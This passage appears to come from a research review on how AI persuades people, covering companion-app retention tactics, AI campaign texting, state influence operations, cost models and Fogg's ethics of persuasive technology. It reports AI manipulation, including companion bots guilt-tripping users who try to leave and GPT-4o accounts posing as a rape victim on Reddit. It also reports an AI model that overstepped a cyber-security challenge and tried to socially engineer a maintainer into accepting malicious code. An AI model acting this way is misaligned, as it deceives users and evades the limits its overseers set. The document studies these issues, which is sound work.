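The promise of one more thing kept people talking out of curiosity, while the other replies made them angry enough to answer back, usually briefly. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three-quarters of them the participant repeated that they were leaving, many politely. One person whose companion had just refused to let go of their arm offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Heyselaar found no sign of politeness towards a plain desktop computer, so people may still be polite to a chatbot that talks like a person even though they no longer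 are to other machines.

The needy and coercive replies also caused resentment. Nearly a third of the conversations that continued after the imaginary grab contained a negative reaction, such as "Are you threatening me?" People who read about the needy and coercive replies were much more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it and think that the company deserved to be sued. The promise of one more thing had none of these effects, even though people recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. It looks like by far the best choice for a company that wants to keep its users talking.

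But each participant met the tactic only once. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15. This suggests that it doesn't need much rapport, but neither conversation was long enough for anyone to get tired of it. The effect may fade with repetition because the tactic relies on curiosity, and a user who has heard "one more thing" every night for a month knows that what follows is usually unimportant. The companies that run these apps could test this with HeartSteps' method, randomising the reply to every goodbye and recording how long people stay that night and whether they still use the app a month later.

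## What deployed systems have achieved

Companies and campaigns seldom publish experiments on the persuasive systems they run. Most of what becomes public is records of how many messages an operator sent, how many people replied, how much it cost and what the operator was trying to do. Such records can show whether people engage with a machine without being paid to, but not how much it changed their minds, because there is no comparison group. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), an overview from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists reports of AI in job fraud, extremist recruitment and influence operations, with the caveat that these examples don't show how effective the influence is.

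### Texting voters

A growing number of campaigns tried using AI chatbots to text voters before the November 2026 midterm elections, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. They gave a large language model approved material and instructions for approaching voters. It could then hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters cared about and, in some cases, try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for a West Virginia seat in Congress, used the chatbots even though he describes himself as "personally pretty against AI". He said this was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign.

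Convos co-founder Tom Carroll told Deseret News (2026) that the company trains its chatbots entirely on a candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points. It sends mass texts hoping to start conversations, and voters can reply at any time until the campaign ends. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that campaigns also use what the chatbots learn about each voter to shape later messages. A conversation may therefore be useful to a campaign even if it doesn't change the voter's mind.

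Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), citing CBS, gives figures for one campaign that texted voters. The campaign reported a response rate of 1.7 per cent, and 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed for an hour or more. At those rates, 100,000 texts would produce 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 conversations of an hour or longer. An hour is much longer than the typical experiment, but it may have included only a few messages because people can leave long gaps between texts.

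Whether 1.7 per cent is low depends on how many people answer ordinary political texts. TelcoNews reported that the companies behind another system, IONCandidate, gave its peak response rate as 4.77 per cent and called this nearly five times the industry standard for political mobilisation. That would put the standard at about 1 per cent, making 1.7 per cent better than usual. But these figures come from the companies selling the system, which looks better if the standard is low.

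The same companies described a campaign in which nearly 71,000 texts had a response rate of 2 per cent. Nearly 14 per cent of the people who engaged became donors, and they made 115 contributions, or about one for every 600 texts. These figures are inconsistent if "engaged" just means "replied", because 2 per cent of 71,000 is about 1,400 people, and 14 per cent of those is about 200 donors, too many to have made only 115 contributions. Perhaps many of the replies were requests to stop and weren't counted as engagement. Even if all the figures are right, they don't show that the chatbot raised the money, because some of the donors might have given after an ordinary text with a link, or after no text at all.

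### Getting people to start talking

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* gives clearer figures on take-up. The researchers used Meta advertisements to recruit people to talk to a chatbot, and one advertisement offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 102 (1.2 per cent) wrote at least one message and 73 (0.9 per cent) wrote at least two. The rest didn't all refuse the offer, because many people scroll past advertisements without reading them.

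An earlier advertisement that offered no payment produced 55 conversations for about $200, while the version that offered payment produced 102 for about $96. Offering payment therefore brought in nearly four times as many conversations per dollar of advertising, although the payments themselves cost more than the advertising did. Judging from the transcripts, people recruited through Meta were also less persuadable or less willing to engage than participants from Prolific. Studies on Prolific may therefore overstate the effect on other people, even those who start a conversation.

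None of these figures compares machines with people. Voters also ignore human canvassers or hang up on them, so low take-up is a disadvantage for machines only if people are more willing to talk to a human. A campaign could test this by sending everyone the same opening text, but truthfully telling half of them that a volunteer will answer any reply and the other half that an AI will.

### Influence operations

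When covert influence operations use a company's AI, the company can see what the operators asked it to do. In May 2024 OpenAI reported on five operations, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, which mainly used its models to write text such as social media posts and comments. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which rates the impact of such operations from 1 to 6.

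AI has often had only a supporting role. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that the accounts used ChatGPT to write promotional posts but not the material on the institute's website, which included copied and misattributed academic work.

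In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more operations, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russians ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, and hired local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The Russians used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of their claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials, as Antoniuk reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

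The Russian operators also said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet reported that one such event had taken place, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring entry to people who profess support for Bandera. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the Russian operation 5 out of 6, the first it had disrupted at that level.

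That is a wide reach for a hoax at a school, but it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. A far-right Polish politician may well have detested Bandera already. The reach is also hard to attribute to AI, because the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, and only a minority of the work was generating fakes. Those reports aren't reliable evidence of success either, since OpenAI found that the operators had taken credit for events they didn't cause.

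The Iranian operation used AI more for its content. The operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors. Nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies.

The same people, using the same AI, seem to have reached a larger audience when they published through established outlets. Not every placement needed an editor's approval, as one fake author posted in a section of the American site Daily Kos that its staff don't review. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the operators produce writing authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which an Iranian operation would have struggled to do a few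 years earlier. Mass commenting, which relies on scale, one of Fogg's six advantages, achieved little here. Fluency in a foreign language probably achieved more, though Fogg doesn't list it.

### Is persuasion missing outside the studies?

Tadepalli argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use a persuader that beats champion debaters, its effects ought to be visible somewhere. He points to the poor response to campaign texts and the weakness of influence operations. He also cites the $187 million or more that campaigns spent on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of that and lost badly. If the advertisements had worked, he would expect a late swing to the Republicans that the polls partly missed. The polls instead underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

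His explanation is that experiments make persuasion easy. Participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and read long messages from a source they trust by default.

Some of Tadepalli's evidence concerns advertisements made with AI. Viewers can't argue with an advertisement, so the failure of these advertisements is weak evidence about chatbots. The party that bought most of them also may not have done most of the texting. Parsi, for one, is a Democrat. Tadepalli supports his point about influence operations with OpenAI's 2024 report, although the month before he wrote, OpenAI had reported the operation that it rated 5.

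The likely effects are also too small to detect in election results. Suppose a campaign texts every voter, 1.7 per cent reply, and one in ten of those who reply switch to its candidate, which would be a remarkable success. The candidate's share of the vote would rise by 0.17 percentage points (0.017 × 0.1), and the lead over a single opponent by 0.34 points. A four-point polling error, more than ten times as large, could hide that change.

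Advertisements reach many more people, but each probably has a small effect. The researchers who advertised on Meta asked 12 experts how much of a political video's effect in a survey experiment would remain in real advertising. The median answer was 14 per cent, which would reduce the 5-point lasting effect in their own experiment to 0.7 points. The lowest answer, 1 per cent, would reduce it to 0.05 points. The election is evidence against a very large total effect, because pollsters would very likely have noticed if chatbots had moved most voters by the 10 points or so that experiments find, and mostly in one direction.

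A campaign could measure its own effect by sending everyone the same opening text, then randomly assigning half of those who reply to the persuasive chatbot and half to one that only answers questions about where and when to vote. The supposed effect among people who reply is 10 points, which a survey of about 800 of them would be enough to detect by the usual statistical standards. At a response rate of 1.7 per cent, the campaign would need to send about 46,000 texts, provided that everyone who replies also answers the survey. Texting a random half of its voters and surveying everybody would be impractical, because the effect across everyone texted would be only 0.17 points, and detecting that takes about 1.4 million people in each group.

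In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, accepts that AI can persuade people and that this is "pretty big news". But he argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that shifting an established view is harder still. He expects these obstacles to limit AI persuasion, for good purposes and bad, for the foreseeable future.

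The records support Simon on attention. Low take-up reduces a machine's total effect, but it doesn't imply that the machine is bad at persuading the people who use it. Kalla's eight-week experiment with a covert chatbot is consistent with this. Simon's point about established views is less certain. In the contest with expert debaters and canvassers, the AI won over nearly half of the people who had initially opposed a proposal. However, many participants may not have thought much about those policy proposals, and lifelong party loyalty could be far harder to change.

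### Persuasion that leaves no trace

Tadepalli also asks whether anyone has seen effective AI persuasion online. He mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China, and doubts that they changed anyone's mind. But people notice clumsy accounts more easily than good covert persuaders, which look like any other user. Whoever runs a good one also has little reason to publish the results.

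Researchers from Zurich ran one such operation, secretly posting arguments by GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, puts the AI accounts at the 98th percentile of real users for changing minds. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that the same model wrote in the style of the forum, the model scored at about the 78th percentile. In this case a model appears to have done better on the real forum than in a laboratory, the opposite of what Tadepalli would expect.

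The Reddit result is only a partial counterexample. Its percentile is based on changed minds, whereas the contractors' percentile is based on judgments of argument quality. People who post on that forum have also asked for counter-arguments, so the AI didn't have to get their attention. And the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, so its success wouldn't count as persuasion under Fogg's definition, which excludes deception.

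OpenAI's records are also incomplete, because the company can catch only operators who use its models and give themselves away. Linvill thinks the Russians' use of ChatGPT to report to their bosses helped get them caught. Operators who ran a freely available model on their own computers would not appear in OpenAI's reports.

The absence of hidden persuasion from the public record is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though this doesn't mean that hidden persuasion is succeeding. Linch nevertheless trusts the lack of visible effects more than the experiments, and guesses that AI's persuasive ability lies between that of an ordinary person and an ordinary professional. The guess defines persuasion very broadly, to include building relationships, capturing attention and inventing new ideologies, so AI could be below the professional level overall and still beat professionals in a text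 chat.

AISI describes an incident from the summer of 2026 in which a model went beyond what it was allowed to do in a cyber-security challenge. Among other things, it used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Such an attempt needs to convince only one person, so it would not show up in election results or average opinion even if it succeeded.

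### Ordinary answers and personal agents

Getting people's attention is much less of an obstacle when they start the conversation. About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42 per cent of those users use them to search for information, according to a Pew survey cited in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026).

People may not often ask chatbots about politics, though. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate of 650,000 political questions a week, from research that a Democratic-aligned public relations firm commissioned. If that covers the whole country, with roughly 130 million users, it amounts to one question a week for every 200 users, so at most 4 per cent of them would ask even one over eight weeks. The estimate is rough, and the rate probably rises before an election,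 but it makes rare exposure a more plausible reason for Kalla's weak result.

Chatbots may also use persuasive techniques when nobody has told them to persuade. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, tested this with questions from 40 popular Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and things people wanted explained simply. Five models answered the questions in simulated conversations, with an AI playing the user in 15 styles, such as argumentative or venting. Another AI checked the replies for 40 persuasive techniques.

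The chatbots were not instructed to persuade, but they used at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. Of 372 popular human comments on the same posts, 63.4 per cent contained one. Logical appeals appeared in 68.9 per cent of the chatbots' replies and 22.6 per cent of the human comments. People relied more than the chatbots did on negative emotions and the experiences of non-experts. In conversations about mental health, the chatbots used encouragement in 53.1 per cent of replies, compared with 19.6 per cent overall.

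The near-perfect score is largely due to a broad definition, which counts giving reasons as a logical appeal. Logical appeals were most common, at 82 per cent, on the forum where people had asked for explanations. Long answers also have more room for techniques than short comments. Most of these replies wouldn't be persuasion in Fogg's sense, because nobody was trying to change the user's view. Because the users were simulated, the audit can count techniques but can't measure their effect on people. It suggests that a company could hide deliberate persuasion fairly easily, because users are already used to chatbots supporting their answers with reasons and figures.

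Personal agents, which carry out tasks for a user, can affect what happens without persuading anyone. If someone asks an agent to book a hotel and accepts whatever it picks, the agent decides which hotel gets the money without changing the user's opinion of hotels. Records of how many people use such agents would therefore show only their reach, and a study that measured only attitudes would miss this kind of influence.

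## How the features combine, with a worked calculation

A campaign that texts voters wants to know how far it moves everyone on its list, including the people who never reply. In a simple model, that average is the product of three terms:

average effect on everyone approached = take-up × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts

The model counts people who don't reply as unmoved. Multiplying the average effect by the number of people approached gives the total effect. If the campaign approaches the same people several times, the total also depends on whether the effects add up.

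Fogg's features act on different parts of this calculation, and most of them could lower one part while raising another.

| Feature | What it may raise | What it may lower |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Number of occasions; share that lasts, if reminders renew it | Take-up, if people block the sender |
| Anonymity | Take-up, by sparing people embarrassment; effect, through franker conversation | Effect, if the persuader lacks personal data |
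| Data volume | Effect per conversation | Take-up, if people find it intrusive |
| Many modalities | Take-up and effect | Effect, if speech slows the machine down |
| Scale | Number of people approached | Take-up, if too many persuaders use it |
| Ubiquity | Number of occasions | Take-up of later approaches |

### A texting campaign

This calculation is only illustrative, because its figures come from different settings. The take-up, 1.7 per cent, is the response rate an American campaign reported for its texts. The effect, 13.9 points, is how far AI moved paid British participants in the contests with debaters.

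Multiplying 0.017 by 13.9 gives an average shift of 0.24 points across everyone texted. Five to ten months after those contests, 1.9 points of the AI's effect remained, which would reduce the average to 0.03 points.

Even 0.24 may be too high. Some replies to campaign texts just ask the sender to stop, whereas everyone in the contests had at least two exchanges. The people most likely to reply may also be the candidate's supporters, whom the campaign can move least. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed to a proposal and 3.7 among people who started out fairly favourable, perhaps because the latter had less room to move.

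The same model can be used to compare the AI with a canvasser. Professional canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points, and the AI they competed against moved it by 12.8. To match the AI's average effect, a canvasser would need about 1.9 times as many of the people approached to agree to talk (12.8 ÷ 6.9), or 3.2 per cent instead of 1.7.

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) found little sign that nearly twice as many people would talk to a human as to a chatbot. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to imagine that a campaign they disagreed with wanted to talk about an issue they cared about. They randomised whether the campaign would use a person or an AI chatbot, and whether it wanted to inform or persuade. Willingness to take part was almost the same for the person and the chatbot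 in both countries, and the confidence intervals rule out a difference of much more than 0.2 points on a seven-point scale.

That does not support the idea that a canvasser would get 1.9 times the take-up. But average willingness was a little under 4 out of 7, which is hard to reconcile with a response rate of 1.7 per cent, so people's answers about imaginary invitations may not predict how they respond to real ones. A canvasser on the doorstep is also harder to ignore than a text, and may achieve more in person than the 6.9 points she achieved by typing.

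### Which term matters most

Doubling any of the three terms doubles the result, so each term's importance depends on how much it can realistically change. The next table varies one term at a time and keeps the others at their values in the example. The effect is measured immediately after the conversation unless a row gives a different time.

| Term | Range | Average shift (points) | Highest ÷ lowest |
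|---|---|---|---|
| Take-up | 0.9% (at least two messages after a paid advertisement) to 4.77% (a texting system's reported peak) | 0.13 to 0.66 | 5.3 |
| Effect per conversation | 4.7 points (untrained people) to 15.9 (the most persuasive AI tested) | 0.08 to 0.27 | 3.4 |
| Share that lasts | 14% (after five to ten months) to 100% (immediately) | 0.03 to 0.24 | 7.1 |

The share of the effect that lasts has the widest range, but a campaign can remove much of that variation by holding its conversations just before the election. The effect per conversation has the narrowest range, even though it covers persuaders from amateurs to the best AI.

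Take-up also has far more room to grow than the table shows. If everyone replied, instead of 1.7 per cent, the average effect would be 59 times as large. Better arguments could increase it only about sevenfold, because an effect of 13.9 points would then reach the end of a 100-point scale.

Tappin (2025) makes a general version of this argument in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. He points out that some digital content reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. An ordinary message that many people see will therefore usually change more minds than an excellent one that few people see.

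This is a convincing account of why some messages have much more impact than others. But whether a persuader should spend its next dollar on exposure depends on what each improvement costs. Telling an AI to use facts added about 2.3 points to its effect in the British experiments and cost almost nothing. Raising take-up usually means buying advertisements or paying people to talk, and most campaigns that want to reach a hundred times as many people are unable to do so.

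Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, doubt that AI will change exposure much. They expect it to reinforce existing habits, and most people to keep seeing little political news. An assistant that people already use for other things might still reach them, since they don't need to be persuaded to start talking to it. In Kalla's eight-week experiment, covert argument moved people by the equivalent of only 1 percentage point, against 21 for one open conversation. But if only 1.7 per cent of people had agreed to the open conversation, its average effect across everyone invited would have been 0.36 points (0.017 × 21), less than the covert chatbot's. The true covert effect may have been zero, so this comparison shows how much take-up matters but doesn't show that covert persuasion works.

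### Chatbots against advertisements

A campaign that can't afford canvassers for everyone will probably buy advertisements, so a chatbot has to outperform advertisements. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* compares the two, including the cost of getting people's attention.

Its first experiment, with 5,198 participants, was about whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges. Some participants chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while others watched a three-minute video of a teacher describing gifted students who couldn't afford college because of their immigration status. The chat and the video each raised the share of people in support by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later. The chatbot did equally well whether it called itself a human or an AI.

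The second experiment covered three issues and replaced the long video with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The advertisements won over almost exactly the same share of people as conversations with a newer Claude model. On the full five-point scale, the advertisements did slightly better, by 0.06.

The researchers then estimated what each extra supporter would cost outside a survey:

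| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (pp) | Cost per extra supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through an unpaid Meta invitation | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta invitation offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbots look cheaper only because the calculation assumes that a real advertisement retains 1 per cent of the effect measured in the survey, while a chatbot retains all of it. Some difference is reasonable, because people who choose to start a conversation are presumably paying attention. But 1 per cent was the lowest of the 12 experts' estimates. With their median estimate of 14 per cent, an extra supporter would cost about $7 through advertising ($0.05 ÷ 0.007), far less than through any of the chatbots.

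The price of the advertisements also matters. Practitioners recalled paying five cents a view during the 2024 election, but Google's own figures were between 0.27 and 0.81 cents. At Google's prices, an extra supporter would cost $5 to $16 even if the advertisement kept only 1 per cent of its effect. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends more on these assumptions than on anything the experiments measured.

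So few people would agree to talk to the chatbot that it would also win fewer supporters than advertising for each person reached. The researchers estimated that showing the paid Meta invitation to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 extra supporters, or 0.04 per hundred people reached. A month of YouTube advertising would reach 42 million people and win 21,000 supporters, or 0.05 per hundred. The calculation assumes a conversation is a hundred times as effective as an advertisement, but fewer than one in a hundred people shown the invitation would have one. Prolific was the cheapest source of conversations, but it had only about 110,000 active users in the country, enough for 5,500 extra supporters.

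Newer chatbots have since beaten advertisements in surveys. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models. On college tuition for immigrants, four chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a short video. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, but this comparison is weaker because the video appeared as a blank page. The researchers instead used a result from their earlier study, reweighted to match the new participants.

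If a chatbot's lasting effect were also 1.5 times as large as before, the cost of an extra supporter would fall from $48–74 to about $32–49. This saving is useful but much smaller than the fourteenfold change from using the experts' median for advertisements. Better models may not be the only reason for the improvement. The new chatbots typically wrote 614 words per conversation in the first experiment, while the old ones wrote fewer than 300 and had instructions to listen and build rapport. The contests with debaters suggest that the extra text alone would help.

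Campaigns ultimately want votes rather than agreement about college tuition. Lin and colleagues (2025) studied persuasion by 12 models around elections in three countries, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites their work as evidence that AI can shift voters' preferences. They also compared the AI's effects with those of political advertisements measured in earlier experiments. Chen and colleagues object that the participants and settings differed, so the AI may not be the cause of any gap. The comparison also covers people who have already started a conversation, and leaves out the difficulty of getting them to start one.

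Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, adds that far fewer people may be willing to discuss politics with a chatbot for five or ten minutes than to watch a 15- or 30-second advertisement. He argues that the effect of a chatbot depends on what it replaces. If a campaign moves money from advertisements to chatbots, it gains only the difference between their effects, which could be negative even if the chatbot is more persuasive in every survey experiment.

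### Features that get in each other's way

A campaign that promises anonymity can't collect some of the data that personalisation needs. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, personalisation made conversations about 5 per cent more effective. The promise would make up for losing that benefit if it raised take-up from 1.7 per cent to about 1.8. That seems a good trade, especially since an anonymous person can still tell the chatbot what worries him about a policy. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch provide weak evidence that some people would accept the offer. In the United Kingdom, the more people tended to avoid political conversations, the more favourably they compared talking to an AI with talking to a person. The American result pointed the same way but could be due to chance, and neither sample was offered anonymity.

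Persistence can leave fewer people to persuade, because some block the sender. Suppose, as an invented example, that a campaign sends ten texts, and each gets replies from 1.7 per cent of the recipients who haven't yet replied. After ten texts, nearly 16 per cent will have replied. But if a fifth of those who haven't replied block the number after each text, only about 7 per cent will have replied after ten, and sending more texts could never raise the total above about 8 per cent.

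The choice of persuader could make this worse. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that people who imagined being approached by an AI were more inclined to avoid future campaign contact, by 0.38 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 0.50 in the United Kingdom, though they were no less willing to take part. An openly persuasive aim had a similar effect. A campaign that measured only the response to its first text would miss this avoidance.

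Voice may remove the advantage of speed. At 150 words a minute, one of the 294-word replies that beat the debaters would take about two minutes to say, and the AI's side of a typical 14-minute conversation would take nearly 13 minutes, which few people would stay on the phone to hear. If speaking cut the AI's effect from 14 points to 10, as slowing down its typing did, a phone call would need about 1.4 times the take-up of a text chat to do equally well, unless the voice itself added to the effect.

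### Which combinations researchers have tested

Researchers have tested some features together, and the results give little reason to assume that separate gains multiply. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* varied models, training, instructions and personal data in the same set of experiments. Training after the initial stage raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent, and instructions by as much as 27 per cent. Multiplying these gains (1.51 × 1.27) would suggest a combined gain of 92 per cent, but each is a best case, and the best instructions for one model may not suit another. Chen and colleagues found this when they reused the instruction to rely on information. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's effect slightly, from 18.5 to 19.2 points, but reduced GPT-4.1's from 17.1 to 12.7.

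Similar interactions can affect take-up. In the British half of Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment, an openly persuasive aim made people less willing to talk to a human campaigner, by about 0.4 points on the seven-point scale according to the published coefficients. It made almost no difference to their willingness to talk to an AI. The American half showed no clear interaction.

No study described here measures all three terms for the same people. The data from the Meta advertisements cover take-up but not opinions, while the survey experiments measured opinions but paid people to take part. It is also unknown whether anonymity raises take-up enough to make up for the lost data, and whether a fast text chat does better than a slower phone call once take-up is counted.

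The largest untested assumption is about how the effects of repeated conversations combine. Suppose someone has twelve conversations about a policy, each of which alone would leave a shift of 1.9 points several months later. Together they would leave 22.8 points if the effects added up, but only 1.9 if each conversation merely renewed the effect of the one before. Repetition could even reduce support. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes a study in which researchers repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. With repetition, people favourably disposed towards scientific authority found the messages easier to read and became more supportive of action, while those unfavourably disposed found them more exhausting and became less supportive.

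In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) studied how the effects of partisan media build up. They found that the effect of one short article or video could last up to a week, but concluded that measuring the accumulated effect of several would take an unrealistic number of participants. Conversations with AI may be easier to study, because their larger effects can be detected with smaller samples. Researchers could randomly assign people to one, two or four open conversations about the same policy, hold everyone's last conversation on the same day, and ask for their opinions a month later. They would also have to count everyone who dropped out.

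## Ethical objections, disclosure and regulation

Several of the advantages Fogg claimed for computers look less attractive to the person being persuaded. Persistence, for example, is useful to a program's owner but tiresome for anyone who has to keep refusing its requests. In the ethics chapter of *Persuasive Technology*, Fogg lists six concerns that he thinks are unique to persuasive technology. He had websites, games and gadgets in mind, and some of the concerns apply more to conversational AI than others do.

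### Fogg's six concerns

1. Novelty can mask persuasive intent. Cerejo (2018), in *The Ethics Of Persuasion*, points out that most people have learned to distrust emails from Nigerian princes but are less wary of newer things, such as voice interfaces. *Ethical Reflections on Persuasive Technology* raises the same worry about AI products. Chatbots themselves are no longer novel, and nearly everyone recognises one. Paid recommendations inside a chatbot's advice are newer, and few people spot them.
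2. Persuaders can exploit the good reputation of computers. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander (1999), in *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology*, note that people expect some dishonesty from a car salesman but none from a heart-rate monitor. This still holds for people who trust AI. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that such people were easier for a chatbot to persuade, while frequent users of AI were harder.
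3. Computers can be proactively persistent. Cerejo's son gave up his phone for Lent and came back to hundreds of notifications from a single game. An ordinary chatbot waits for its user to begin, so the concern applies less to it than to companion apps that try to stop people leaving or systems that text voters.
4. Computers control the possible replies. Cerejo describes a social network that blocked its mobile website and told visitors to install its app, with no way to dismiss the message. Free conversation loosens this control, because users can object, change the subject or ask for another option. But a chatbot that recommends products still decides which ones its user hears about.
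5. Computers can affect emotions but can't be affected by them. A saleswoman may drop her pitch when a customer starts to cry. A chatbot will do so only if its training or instructions lead it to, so the customer depends on the foresight of people who aren't there.
6. Computers cannot bear responsibility. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander say that if a slot machine entices people to gamble away their savings, its creators and purchasers are responsible, along with the gamblers. That remains true of AI, but there are now more people to blame. One company may train the model and another write its instructions, and neither of them wrote the sentence that misled the user.

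### Weighing gains and losses

For complicated cases, Fogg recommends stakeholder analysis. The designer lists everyone the product affects and what each has to gain and lose, then identifies who could gain most and who could lose most. She judges these gains and losses in terms of values, and finally acknowledges the values and assumptions she brought to the analysis.

In his 1998 paper, Fogg tried a simple ethical test of persuasive products, which was to compare who gains and who loses. A slot machine with a compelling story benefits its manufacturer and the casino, while players lose money and time. A system that checks whether restaurant staff wash their hands benefits customers, but the staff lose privacy and trust. Fogg thought these products might be questionable because somebody loses, whereas everyone seems to gain from a program that encourages children to eat fruit.

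The method provides no way to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, so two careful people could agree on every entry for the restaurant and still disagree about whether to install the system. Fogg called his table "highly subjective". The analyst will also often work for the company with the most to gain, and acknowledging a bias doesn't remove it. The method is better for identifying people the designers forgot than for deciding what the company owes them.

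Fogg didn't rely on this balance alone. His chapter treats some methods as always unethical, and others, such as surveillance, as red flags.

### The principles of 1999

Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander, who worked in Fogg's laboratory, had already proposed a set of rules. They examine a persuader's motivations, methods and outcomes separately. For example, three people might urge a stranger to eat more fruit, one out of kindness, one to support the family farm and one hoping he will eat a bad piece and fall ill. All three intend to get him to eat more fruit, but their motivations differ in a way that matters.

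They offer eight principles and treat violations as risk factors, so a design becomes more suspect with each principle it violates. Every principle has difficulties.

| Principle | Objection |
|---|---|
| Don't aim at an outcome that would be unethical without the technology | What is harmless from one salesman may not be harmless from a system that talks to millions |
| Don't act from a motive that would be unethical in ordinary persuasion | Motives are often mixed, and outsiders can't see them |
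| Take responsibility for all reasonably predictable outcomes | It is hard to say what is predictable when a model composes its own arguments |
| Respect users' privacy at least as much as your own | A designer who cares little about his own privacy can ignore everyone else's |
| Closely scrutinise any technology that passes personal information to a third party | A company can use the information against the user without passing it on |
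| Disclose motivations, methods and intended outcomes, unless this would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal | Most persuaders think their goal is ethical, and disclosure often weakens persuasion |
| Don't misinform | True statements can mislead |
| Don't try to persuade people of anything you wouldn't consent to be persuaded of yourself | People differ in what they want and need |

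The last principle is their golden rule, which they support with the philosopher John Rawls's idea of choosing rules without knowing one's own place in society. Someone who didn't know whether they would be persuading or being persuaded would want both people to benefit.

Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander raise an objection to the golden rule themselves. A father who smokes a pack a day designs a program to get his teenage son to stop smoking, although he wouldn't consent to being persuaded to stop. He breaks the rule, but few people would condemn him. As they word it, the rule can also be too lenient. A designer who loves financial risk might happily let a program talk him into speculative shares, and so feel free to sell them to pensioners. Rawls's test would rule this out, because behind the veil he might turn out to be a pensioner.

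### An assistant that earns commission

A single case makes the two methods easier to compare. Suppose an assistant has helped a man for two years. Its data show that he sleeps badly, doesn't earn much and tends to buy things late at night when he is upset. He asks it to recommend a mattress, and the company that runs the assistant earns a commission on some brands.

In a stakeholder analysis, the man could gain a suitable mattress with little effort, and perhaps a free assistant that the commissions pay for. He could lose money, privacy and the chance of a better mattress. The company and its sponsors gain sales, while manufacturers that don't pay, including any that make better mattresses, lose them. The company probably gains the most, because it earns a little from each of many people. Most users lose little, but someone who can't afford the purchase may lose a lot. Whether this is acceptable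 depends on how good the sponsored mattresses are and how much weight the analyst gives to the few people who are badly hurt.

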